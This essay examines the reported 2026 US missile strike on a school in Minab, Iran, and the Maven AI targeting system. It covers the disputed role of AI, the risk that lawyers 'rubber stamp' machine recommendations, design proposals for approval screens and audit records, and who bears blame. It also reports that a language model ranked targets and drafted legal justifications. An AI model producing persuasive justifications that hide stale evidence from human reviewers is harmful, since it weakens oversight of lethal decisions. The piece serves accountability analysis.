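On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school had once stood inside the compound of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but a wall had separated the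 two for about a decade.

The US military was using Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. If ten legal advisers had divided the targets equally and worked without a break, they would have had about 14 minutes for each one.

This calculation exaggerates the pressure on the lawyers, because forces prepare many targets long in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who say the compound had probably been on a US target list compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. People would have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Early preparation gives lawyers more time, but the information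 they approve can go out of date before the strike.

According to news accounts, the targeting records wrongly described the site as military, but the accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Bloomberg later reported that heavy reliance on AI was also a factor, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to the Hindustan Times' account of that report, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The officials also mentioned a shortened timetable and cuts in civilian-protection staff. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software.

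The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) adds, also from Bloomberg, that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. It stresses that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The US commander for the region said that people made the final decisions on what to strike. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but no court has ruled on this allegation.

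The strike intensified wider criticism of AI-assisted targeting. In an AFP article published by Gulf News, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde asks what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of giving a "rubber stamp" to the machine's recommendations. The risk grows if software also supplies the legal argument. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. If so, a lawyer could receive a well-written justification based on the same outdated record used to select the target.

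DiNapoli's general reply to the objection that people can't keep up with machines is that a person can control a system without repeating all its work, as a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, while an approver who sees only the words "Revolutionary Guard compound" may have no sign that anything is wrong, however conscientious she is.

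For that reason, the approval screen should show how old the evidence is. A lawyer would learn more from a message such as "Classified as military in 2012. No check for civilian use since" than from a paragraph of legal argument. The software could also block approval until someone has compared recent images with older ones. It should list the checks it doesn't perform, so that staff don't assume it detects outdated intelligence. None of this would have revealed the analyst's 2019 note, because the note was in a system with no connection to the screen.

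Commanders also need to find out whether approval has become a formality. A lawyer who approves 995 out of 1,000 targets may be careless, or may be working from an excellent list. Planting errors in the list, much like the practice events for operators on long watches, would help commanders tell the difference. If lawyers miss most of the planted errors at the pace of a real campaign, the force needs more reviewers or fewer strikes.

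US weapons reviews may not cover such software, and according to DiNapoli, the directive on autonomous weapons covers it only if it is built into a weapon. The legal check before each strike may then be the only legal check the software gets.

### Who takes the blame, and who sees the record

A detailed record of an operator's screen can make it look as if she had more control than she did, and she may then be blamed for a failure of the whole system. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher whom DiNapoli cites, calls this kind of misplaced blame a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the failure can absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

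DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. In its first report, the Navy blamed the crew's complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures, and it charged the captain with homicide. But US transport safety investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, another station could take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement. The log recorded which station had control, but investigators also had to study the interface to explain why the crew was confused. According to a news report that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences.

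At the port, a manufacturer could protect itself by logging a warning for every possible problem, then pointing after an accident to the one the operator missed among 200 others. The record therefore has to show how many alerts she was receiving at the time and how long she had to respond. Investigators should also obtain the design decisions, test results and earlier complaints, and ask who had the power to fix the fault. Just Security calls for states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when. Doing this before a mission makes it harder to assign responsibility to the operator afterwards.

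One risk of spreading responsibility is that everyone involved can blame someone else. Ten people may each have had a little control, but none enough to be clearly at fault. DiNapoli's claim that accountability follows naturally if a state ensures meaningful control is therefore too optimistic. The state remains responsible for the conduct of its forces, which matters for compensation even if investigators can't identify one guilty person.

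The record is also useful only to people who can see it. In March, Military Times reported that 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 in the House had written to the Pentagon about the Minab strike. House members asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and whether a person had verified the target. According to EconoTimes, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, and the role of AI remained unresolved.

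Armed forces have good reasons for secrecy, since a full record could reveal a sensor's range or which disguises work against it. But secrecy lets the force that carried out an attack control the evidence about it. A state could give independent investigators with security clearance access to the full record and publish a version without the sensitive details. It could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each record with an outside body straight after the mission. Any later change would produce a different fingerprint, so investigators who gained access years afterwards could check that nobody had altered the record.
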